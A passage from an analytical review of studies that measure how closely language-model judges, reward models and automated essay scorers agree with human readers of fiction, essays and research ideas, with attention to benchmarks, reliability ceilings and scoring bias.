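| Parts that form a coherent whole | 0.27 | 92% | 56% |
| Balance of scene and summary | 0.27 | 92% | 58% |
| Average of all 14 tests | 0.41 | 85% | 30% |

In these figures, experts agreed more about originality than about craft, though one might expect the reverse. The stories themselves may be part of the reason. Nearly all the machine stories failed the test for levels of meaning, whereas more than half of Claude's passed the test for coherence, so coherence probably had more borderline cases to disagree about.

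The experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on which ones, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. That correlation also partly reflects the choice of stories. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and GPT-3.5's about one, so two experts could reach a high correlation just by telling the professional stories from the rest. Even with such an easy contrast, none of the language models tested as judges, all now more than three years old, correlated positively with the experts.

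In a later experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same texts to two kinds of reader. They asked AI models and writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Some of the models had only instructions and examples, while others were versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on the complete works of the author being imitated. Then 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which.

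| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | MFA readers, quality | General readers, quality | MFA readers, style | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The second row gives the study's own estimates, and the first is a conversion of its odds ratios. The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the writing quality of prompted AI. The MFA readers also agreed with one another more on this question, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers leaned towards the AI as a group but hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this low agreement to diverse tastes, but careless reading would produce the same figure, and only a second round of ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

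The experts' agreement also calls for some caution, because the MFA readers had written the human excerpts themselves, although nobody judged their own, and their shared training may have taught them to value the same things. They seem to have disliked the prompted AI excerpts partly for their recognizable machine style. They chose these excerpts less often when a detection program was more confident that a machine had written them, and features such as the density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. The detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the experts on balance preferred to the human excerpts.

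Differences between readers may also explain why studies of AI fiction contradict one another. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) collected five sets of ratings covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then checked which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two clusters, although the models had no information about anyone's expertise. Complex sentences, rich vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most in the cluster made up mainly of lay readers, while variety of theme, sentence rhythm and emotional movement counted for more in the one made up mainly of experts. Literature students appeared in both clusters.

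Marco and colleagues compare preference rates for four sets of texts. Business students favored the AI text 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of experts 13% and 2%. These rates don't isolate the effect of the reader, because each group read different texts. The business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, while the experts who favored the AI text 2% of the time read the *New Yorker* set. The MFA experiment is better evidence of the reader's effect because both groups judged the same excerpts. The gap between them on prompted AI was about 30 percentage points.

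In 2024 Porter and Machery reported that ordinary readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, object that 90.4% of those readers seldom read poetry and that two-thirds did not know the poets in question. They draw on reception theory, which holds that readers help create a text's meaning from what they have read before, and conclude that the study may have measured immediate readability. In their own work on Spanish microfiction, literary scholars tended to give higher marks to anonymous pieces by more experienced authors, though the sample was small. Their objection is strong if the question is lasting literary worth, but weaker if it is what the public enjoys, because most of the public seldom reads poetry either.

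### Upvotes and trained annotators

Two 2025 benchmarks tested machine judges on far more pairs of texts than an expert panel could read, and they give very different impressions.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where people post stories in answer to a prompt and other users vote on them. A judge reads two human-written stories and picks the one it thinks got more upvotes. The researchers kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later of the two, so that its lead could not come from having had more time to collect votes. Winners still tended to be longer, so the researchers removed pairs until the longer story won as often as it lost, which left 2,480 pairs.

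The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, while small open models did so 56% to 60% of the time. Reward models that the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%, even though the best one had only 8 billion parameters.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models. A filter first discarded about 15% of the generated texts for bad grammar, factual errors or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The length matching was loose;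 in English, the preferred texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Fourteen prompted judges, including versions of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators on an average of 53.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%. Two of these four have English results that are identical to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

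The benchmark is best known for the 81.8% that Ying and colleagues report for reward models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. That is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two models of this kind scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three across both languages is about 65%. Comparing 81.8% with 52.7% therefore sets the best single result in one class against the mean of another, which is weak evidence that reasoning explains the gap.

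The low average for prompted judges also conceals large differences between genres:

| Average of the 14 prompted judges | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Poetry | 65% | 56% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% |
| Promotional and public writing | 60% | 38% |

All 14 judges scored above 50% on Chinese fiction and below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, which includes speeches, slogans and blog posts. Judges that were guessing would not all err in the same direction, so their preferences on promotional writing seem to have been fairly consistent and opposed to the annotators'. Averaging these results with the better ones on fiction produces a figure close to chance. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how well the judges evaluate stories, especially since the benchmark also covers product manuals, cover letters and minutes of meetings.

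The figures for poetry and scripts are much less reliable. The Chinese poetry set appears to have only 11 pairs, since two reward models' scores of 18.2% and 81.8% match two and nine correct choices out of 11. The 95% confidence intervals for those scores are about 2% to 52% and 48% to 98%. English poetry appears to have about 25 pairs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 80% there, though encouraging, represents only about 20 correct choices. The benchmark as a whole shows very little about machine judges of poetry.

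### Why the benchmarks give different pictures

The labels come from different people doing different tasks. A story's upvote total combines the quick reactions of everyone who chose to vote. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humor, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench used a rubric that they had practiced on 50 examples with agreed scores. Some of their agreement reflects what the trainers taught them, as Amabile's ban on training judges implies. A model that predicts what amuses a forum could still be poor at predicting what trained annotators call creative.

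The texts also differ. The Reddit stories come from thousands of amateurs whose skill varies widely, so many pairs probably differ fairly plainly in competence. WritingPreferenceBench compares one language model's output with another's, and nearly all of it is fluent. Relying partly on fluency would therefore help a judge on the Reddit stories but do little for it on machine texts. Still, some of what a judge learns from human stories does seem to carry over. Fein and colleagues used their reward model to rank new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for 40 prompts, and report that the preferences of 46 crowd-workers were in line with the ranking. The workers compared only the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, which is easier than choosing between two similar stories.

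The benchmarks also removed different surface cues. WritingPreferenceBench filtered out grammatical and factual errors but controlled length only roughly. LitBench balanced length and time of posting but left errors in, although Fein and colleagues saw few stories that had lost because of them. Length and time of posting matter a great deal. When the researchers trained a small reward model on pairs that weren't balanced for time of posting, its accuracy stopped improving at 65%. When they controlled for time but not length, accuracy stopped improving at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

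Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The contrast also depends on the model. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored 62.5% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.1% on LitBench for a model of the same family and size. The two benchmarks are about equally hard for that kind of judge.

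Neither benchmark shows how well a person would do. Nobody has measured how often a typical forum member, or a second crowd of the same size, would pick the winners that LitBench's voters picked, so the benchmark's reliability ceiling is unknown. A judge that matches the votes 73% of the time would be doing well if an average reader matched them 70% of the time, but it would be missing much of what the first crowd responded to if a second crowd matched them 95% of the time. Both benchmarks also left out pairs on which readers were nearly tied, so their scores apply only to the clearer cases.

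### Judges tested in 2026

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, a test of machine judges on long documents. Its creative-writing part samples 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it shows how newer models do on the old material but is not an independent check of the earlier result. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time.

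A judge whose verdict changes with the order is right once and wrong once, and so scores 50% on that pair whatever the texts are like. This makes it possible to work out how often each judge matched the annotators when it kept to its verdict:

| Judge, with a plain prompt | Overall match | Pairs on which the verdict flipped | Match on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 64% | 21% | 68% |
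| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

The judges, including one more version of Qwen3-32B, score 58% on average. This is slightly above the 2025 average, but with 263 pairs each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so most of the differences between judges could be due to chance. Consistency and agreement with readers are largely unrelated. Kimi-K2.6 had the most consistent verdicts of these seven judges but matched the annotators only a little more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on most pairs, but it matched the annotators on 72 of the 100 pairs where its verdicts were consistent. An evaluator could use such a judge by asking it twice and passing the pairs with conflicting verdicts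 to a person, although here that person would have to read more than half of the pairs.

A judge that gives scores can put nearly everything at the top of the scale, a failure that comparisons avoid. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked 115 readers to rate 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The readers rated the two groups about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The machine judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every AI story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, so its scores could barely separate good stories from mediocre ones.

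On the human stories alone, the rank correlation between judge and readers was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues also found that readers' creativity ratings were linked mainly to their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity ratings were linked most closely to its ratings of elaboration, and not to its ratings of surprise.

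This study is weaker evidence about current judges than its date suggests. Llama 3.3 was already an old model by 2026, and each story had only about two human ratings, which limits how high any correlation could be. Translation may also have hidden some of the differences between the two kinds of story, which readers liked equally. More than 90% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read in Italian was comparing machine-written prose with machine-translated prose.

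Reward models have made modest progress on fiction. Li and colleagues tested open general-purpose models of up to 14 billion parameters and several they trained themselves. The models scored 57% to 70% on LitBench and 53% to 65% on WQ-Arena, another test of writing quality. All fall short of the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached in 2025 by training a small model only on story pairs.

On these results, general-purpose judges in 2026 are not clearly better than their predecessors at predicting which story readers will prefer. This conclusion covers mid-sized, open and older proprietary models. None of the three studies includes the strongest models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better.

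### Whose taste a match captures

When a machine judge matches readers more often than chance, it has picked up something that those readers respond to, but the match does not show what that is or whether other readers respond to it. In the MFA experiment, for example, a rule that always picked the AI excerpt without reading either one would match the general readers 57% of the time and the MFA readers 27% when the AI was only prompted. With fine-tuned AI, the figures would be 70% and 58%. The rule involves no judgment of quality, yet 70% is close to the best prompted judge's score on LitBench, though the two tests are otherwise not comparable.

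Each standard in these studies comes from a particular audience. LitBench reflects what pleased a forum that likes inventive premises and quick payoffs. WritingPreferenceBench records how 11 trained people applied a rubric, and the expert tests reflect the values of American writing programs and literary magazines. Someone who follows Hume will give the expert tests the most weight, and will want proof that the experts can detect things others miss. A pluralist will want a separate result for each audience, because a pooled score may describe none of them, just as the 53.9% average describes none of the genres. A company that recommends stories to casual readers could reasonably use a judge that the editor of a literary magazine should reject.

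Even within one audience, a machine judge that matches the group's ratings may not match a particular reader's, especially when readers agree as little as the general readers did about prompted AI. Fitting a model to each reader, as Marco and colleagues did, is better suited to predicting what one person will like, but it needs many ratings from each person.

The benchmarks also don't test judges on comparing human writing with machine writing, which many will have to do. LitBench pairs human stories with each other, and WritingPreferenceBench does the same with machine texts. Magazines and competitions now receive both. Llama gave every AI story perfect marks, which shows how a judge could go wrong with mixed submissions even if it ranked each kind tolerably well on its own. To check for this, an editor would need a test that pairs human stories with machine stories and uses verdicts from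 readers like the magazine's own.

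## Essay scoring, where raters are trained to agree

Testing organizations have been comparing machine and human judgments of writing since the 1960s. Unlike readers of fiction, their raters are trained to agree. An exam board gives its examiners a rubric and sample scripts with agreed marks, then checks that they apply the rubric the same way, because a student's result should not depend on who reads the essay.

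### From Project Essay Grade to state examinations

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964. He distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities that matter to a reader, from "proxes", the countable features that stand in for them. For example, apt word choice is a trin, and the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for it. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes a first trial in which at least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays and a program counted 30 proxes. Page then used regression to weight the proxes so that they best predicted the teachers' ratings. The ratings correlated at 0.51 with average word length and at 0.32 with essay length.

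Page then used weights fitted on 138 essays to grade 138 others. He printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer under the title "Which one is the computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he considered the five judges indistinguishable.

Critics expected an essay-scoring program to fail on creativity. Page had eight teachers rate each of 256 essays on five traits. Their pooled ratings were least reliable for creativity (0.72) and most reliable for mechanics (0.85). After he corrected for this unreliability, the program's correlation with the ratings was 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. He concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human ratings, not the machine. He may be right, but the corrected correlation shows only that counts of commas and long words correlate with whatever the teachers jointly meant by "creativity".

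The best-known later system, e-rater, works on the same principle. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL examinations, built it to combine measures of grammar, vocabulary and organization in a regression. Texas has used an automated engine for written answers in its state tests since December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that schools asked for 64,489 rescorings of reading answers in spring 2026, and that human scorers raised more than 13,300 results. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores, and people the other 42%. Schools choose which scores to challenge, so these figures don't give an error rate for computers or people, but they show that a second human reader often disagrees with the first.

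### Quadratic weighted kappa

Essay researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the version of weighted kappa in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size. Suppose an examiner and two machines score 100 essays from 1 to 3:

| Examiner's score | Machine A gives 1 / 2 / 3 | Machine B gives 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 essays) | 12 / 8 / 0 | 4 / 16 / 0 |
| 2 (60 essays) | 8 / 44 / 8 | 0 / 60 / 0 |
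| 3 (20 essays) | 0 / 8 / 12 | 0 / 16 / 4 |

Both machines match the examiner on 68 essays and miss by one point on the other 32, so the squared gaps total 32 for each. Their QWKs differ because chance would produce different totals. If Machine A's scores were shuffled at random among the essays, 48 essays would be one point off and 8 two points off, for a total of 48 + 8 × 4 = 80. Its QWK is therefore 1 − 32/80 = 0.60. Machine B gives nearly every essay a 2, so its scores would stay close to the examiner's even if shuffled. Its chance total is 48, and its QWK is 1 − 32/48 = 0.33.

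Some studies also report adjacent agreement, the share of scores within one point, which would be 100% for both machines. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing programs generally treat a QWK above 0.70 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

The other usual test is whether a machine agrees with a human rater as well as two human raters agree with each other. This standard is too low when the machine is trying to match the average of two raters. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) applies the reasoning behind the reliability ceiling to QWK. Uto estimates two better benchmarks, the QWK of a machine as noisy as one human rater and the QWK of a machine that makes no errors.

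| Average QWK | ASAP, school essays | ELLIPSE, essays by English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Program as noisy as one rater | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Program without error | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Standard trained model | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger trained model | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The rows for the stronger models come from other studies with slightly different data, so they are only roughly comparable. On these figures, the models do about as well as one rater, or better, but fall well short of the ceiling.

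Uto's method treats what the raters have in common as the true score, and part of that comes from their training. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reproduces part of a mark scheme for GCSE English Language, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One of its top descriptions includes an "ambitious range of sentence structures" and precise vocabulary. Exam boards train markers to apply such descriptions, and often check their marking by giving them some scripts that senior examiners have already marked. If the markers learn to reward ambitious sentences, they will agree more, and a machine that also rewards them will agree with the markers, whether or not such sentences improve the writing.

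Exam boards still have a good reason to train markers, because they want to be fair to all candidates. But training doesn't always produce strong agreement. ELLIPSE's trained raters, for example, agree at only 0.50. Walland and Benton say that detailed mark schemes have improved agreement less than boards hoped, and may lead teachers to teach only what gains marks.

### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a critic of machine scoring, tested its validity by separating the proxies for quality from quality itself. In 2014 he and three students wrote the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. A typical sentence is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

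*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that all four scoring engines Perelman's group could access gave high marks to nonsense essays produced by the BABEL Generator. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice site where e-rater scored GRE essays from 1 to 6. All scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

ETS researchers confirmed the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version scored them somewhat lower, but still much too high. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize BABEL essays, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, according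 to the breakdown for each task. Human raters had given all but one of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector is unnecessary, since no candidate can run the generator in an examination hall. But candidates can memorize rare words and pad their sentences. ETS had some evidence that this raises scores less than he feared. In an earlier experiment, its researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman considers 5% too few to be conclusive.

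The detector doesn't make e-rater's score depend on meaning. It recognizes one generator's output, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. But we can't tell from nonsense essays how often e-rater misjudges sincere ones, in which long words and developed paragraphs often do accompany better writing. In high-stakes tests, ETS also sends an essay to more human raters when the human and machine scores are far apart. The experiments tested engines that add up weighted features, so they are weak evidence about language models.

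### Differences between groups of writers

A machine can match human raters closely on average and still score some groups higher or lower than they do. Perelman summarizes a 2012 ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and scored essays by African Americans lower than human raters did.

The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in China have students memorize long passages, which a human rater may recognize as off topic while e-rater credits the grammar. Perelman argues that e-rater misses many article errors but is good at spotting non-standard verb forms, so it penalizes one group's departures from standard English more than another's. The evidence he cites doesn't directly test either explanation. The gaps also don't show which score is fairer, since human raters may have biases of their own. A program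 trained on their scores could reproduce those biases without creating a gap.

Researchers working on language models have paid this question less attention. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (He, 2025) examined 29 studies of essay scoring and concluded that fairness and validity remain largely unaddressed.

### Comparative judgement

Some assessment researchers use comparative judgement instead of marks. Examiners choose the better essay in each of many pairs, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time.

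Walland and Benton, who work for the organization that runs three exam boards, tried the method with 15 experienced examiners and compared it with ordinary marking and a simplified mark scheme. Each method used 150 GCSE essays. To check what the scores measured, the researchers correlated them with the same students' marks on a similar essay from another exam paper.

| Method | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours to judge 150 essays |
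|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner, full mark scheme | 0.61–0.73 (earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 | 22 |
| Comparative judgement, 4 comparisons per essay | 0.38 | 0.61 | 18 |
| Comparative judgement, 10 per essay | 0.75 | 0.71 | 46 |
| Comparative judgement, about 19 per essay | 0.87 | 0.74 | 85 |
| Three examiners, simplified mark scheme | 0.84 | 0.71 | 23 |

The reliabilities were calculated differently, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, three examiners using the simplified scheme did about as well as ten comparisons and took half the time, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from pooling several people's opinions rather than from comparison itself.

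Language models remove the hours of human work. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) have a model compare pairs of essays, with each pair shown in both orders, and derive scores from its choices. With one small model, this raised QWK on a set of essays by English learners from 0.02 to 0.63, according to *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). Stronger models may gain less, since a score of 0.02 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

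The British company No More Marking sells comparative judgement with AI judges to schools. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes the company's trial with 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 at 44 schools, in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of that age group. If judges err independently and the two sets of pairs were equally hard, these rates imply that a human judge picks the better essay about 93% of the time and the AI about 86%, so the AI makes about twice as many mistakes.

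No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons, with people seeing each piece of writing twice. A scale built mostly from one model's choices can be highly reliable and still be biased towards the kinds of writing that model tends to choose.

### Language models as essay markers

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), one of the largest recent comparisons, tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. The models received the official rubric but no scored examples. The best, GLM-5.2, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.60, and the median was 0.48, while human raters agree at 0.75. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, but they were tested on only the first 50 essays, and the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. The strongest proprietary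 models may well match a human rater on this task, but 50 essays are too few to be sure.

All the open models behaved somewhat like Machine B. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the human raters, and gave an average of 4 to essays that people scored 6. Their scores also correlated less with the number of words, at 0.42 for the median model compared with 0.73 for the human raters.

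Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn how to convert other measures into human scores, and tested the conversions on the remaining essays:

| Measure converted | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|
| Best single open model | 0.54 |
| Average of the three best open models | 0.62 |
| Number of words | 0.69 |
| Average of the three models plus number of words | 0.76 |

They conclude that calibration, not the models' capacity, limits this kind of scoring, but in their own results, converting the models' scores helped little until they added the word count. Agreement rose mostly because the combined score gave length the same weight that human raters did. Whether it also became a better measure of writing depends on why length and human scores are correlated. Students who write well under time pressure usually write more, but tired raters may also reward length itself. QWK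 cannot distinguish these explanations, so a testing body that chose its scoring system by QWK alone would have good reason to include word count in either case.

The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks fell in the same degree band as human marks 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The AI systems were too sensitive to essay length and range of vocabulary, and were least accurate for the best and weakest students. The project's *OpRaise Report* adds that the systems often agreed closely with one another, and more closely than with the human markers, as they would if they made the same errors.

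A peer-reviewed study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found that two versions of ChatGPT both gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did and strong essays lower marks. Their average marks were still often close to the human averages. This matters most where a mark decides who passes or who gets the top grade.

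How well language models mark essays varies too much between settings for a single figure to summarize. Rangel and Davalos cite a synthesis of 65 studies in which quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

### Do essay scores predict later grades?

There is little direct evidence. Perelman cites a 2013 study in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, accurately predicted course grades for every group of students except African Americans. If that result holds more widely, scores could look valid for a whole class but mislead teachers about some of the students.

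Students in the GCSE experiment wrote both essays in the same examination period, so the correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 do not show how well scores predict later performance. Walland and Benton call the measure "predictive value" and deliberately avoid the term "predictive validity". Both essays also had the same mark scheme, so a scheme that rewarded the wrong things could still produce a high correlation. Grades in later courses would be a more independent test, although the teachers who award them may share the examiners' idea of good writing.

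## Machine judges and reviewers of research ideas and grants

Unlike essay markers, scientists who review research ideas and grant proposals seldom train on examples with agreed marks, and they often disagree. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reviews earlier studies of major funders in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposal often correlated at only 0.2 to 0.4. Machine judges of research are therefore compared against inconsistent human scores, and results published in 2026 differ on how well they match them. The largest study found that machine judges' ratings agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings. Two much smaller studies found that a machine judge agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another.

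### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about questions from their own recent work. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist received five clearly different hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in career length, productivity, citations and past use of AI.

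Three prompted judges rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. OpenAI's model did best, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. This bunching, like that of Llama's scores for stories, makes it hard to tell good ideas from mediocre ones.

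To test more kinds of judge, Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into 5,000 pairs in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis above another. The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each separately | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
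| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork, a leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Model trained on the survey, range over four fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Model trained and tested on biology only | 69% | 62% | 67% |

The judges often gave both hypotheses the same rating, and every tie counted as an error because the test contained no pairs that the scientists had tied. The results below 50% therefore don't mean that the judges preferred bad ideas. Direct comparison removes the ties, but the judges' choices then shifted when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of better.

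### The model trained on the survey

Bao and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' preferences. They used the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term that required a wider gap in score when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, so the model could learn something about the person as well as the idea. The reported improvement of up to 27% is relative to models that score each hypothesis separately. The model for all fields beats o4-mini's direct comparisons by only one or two percentage points on novelty, and it does worse on feasibility in biology. Its clearer advantage is that it gives each hypothesis a fixed score, which doesn't depend on how someone words a question about a pair.

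The researchers also report that the model exceeds the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from 26,731 conference submissions, mostly in computer science. For pairs of these papers, they checked how often one set of reviewers ranked the two in the same order as another set. The two papers usually had different reviewers, so a single lenient reviewer could reverse the order. The trained model had an easier task in this respect, because it predicted choices that one person made on one scale. Even so, the version for all fields fell below 61% on feasibility in biology (57%) and chemistry (59%). Agreement between two scientists rating the same hypotheses would be a much better benchmark, but the survey normally had only one rater for each hypothesis.

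A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, so the ideas it considered novel tended to be slightly less feasible. When scientists said which ideas they would pursue, probability counted more than twice as much as either novelty or feasibility. A foundation that trained a judge on such choices would probably get one that favoured safe projects.

### What a correlation of 0.35 means here

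Because the survey had only one rater per hypothesis, it can't be used to estimate the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with one scientist's ratings. If two scientists' ratings would have correlated at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.45, and a judge that correlates at 0.35 with one scientist would reach more than three quarters of it. If their ratings would have correlated at 0.57, the ceiling is 0.75, and the same judge would reach less than half of it.

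Differences in leniency between scientists also lower the figure, because a judge cannot adjust for a particular scientist who never gives more than a 6. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the prompted judges also did poorly on the pairwise test, which removes such differences. The raters' personal knowledge may matter more. They had already done the research, so they probably knew things about the puzzle that no summary contained. They also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. Giving the judges a persona based on the scientist's ideas helped in most settings, though not significantly for o4-mini, and it made some novelty ratings less accurate.

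### Two studies in which the judge matched the experts

In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes ideas for AI research and used language models to compare it with rival systems. To check the judges, they had three experts score 72 ideas without knowing which of six systems had produced each one. Across six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59.

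A judge that tracked the experts' shared view perfectly would correlate with one of them at √0.57, or about 0.75. If 0.59 is Astra's average correlation with single experts, dividing it by that ceiling gives a correlation of about 0.78 with the shared view, slightly above a typical expert's 0.75. If 0.59 is instead its correlation with the average of all three experts, the ceiling would be about 0.89, and Astra would fall below the 0.67 or so that a fourth expert would have reached.

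The other favourable result comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which looked for research directions that make sense but that few existing researchers are likely to think of. An automated system ran small experiments on 40 ideas and wrote a report on each. Fifty people with postgraduate degrees and relevant expertise then compared ten pairs of reports, five people to a pair, without knowing which method had produced which idea. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%.

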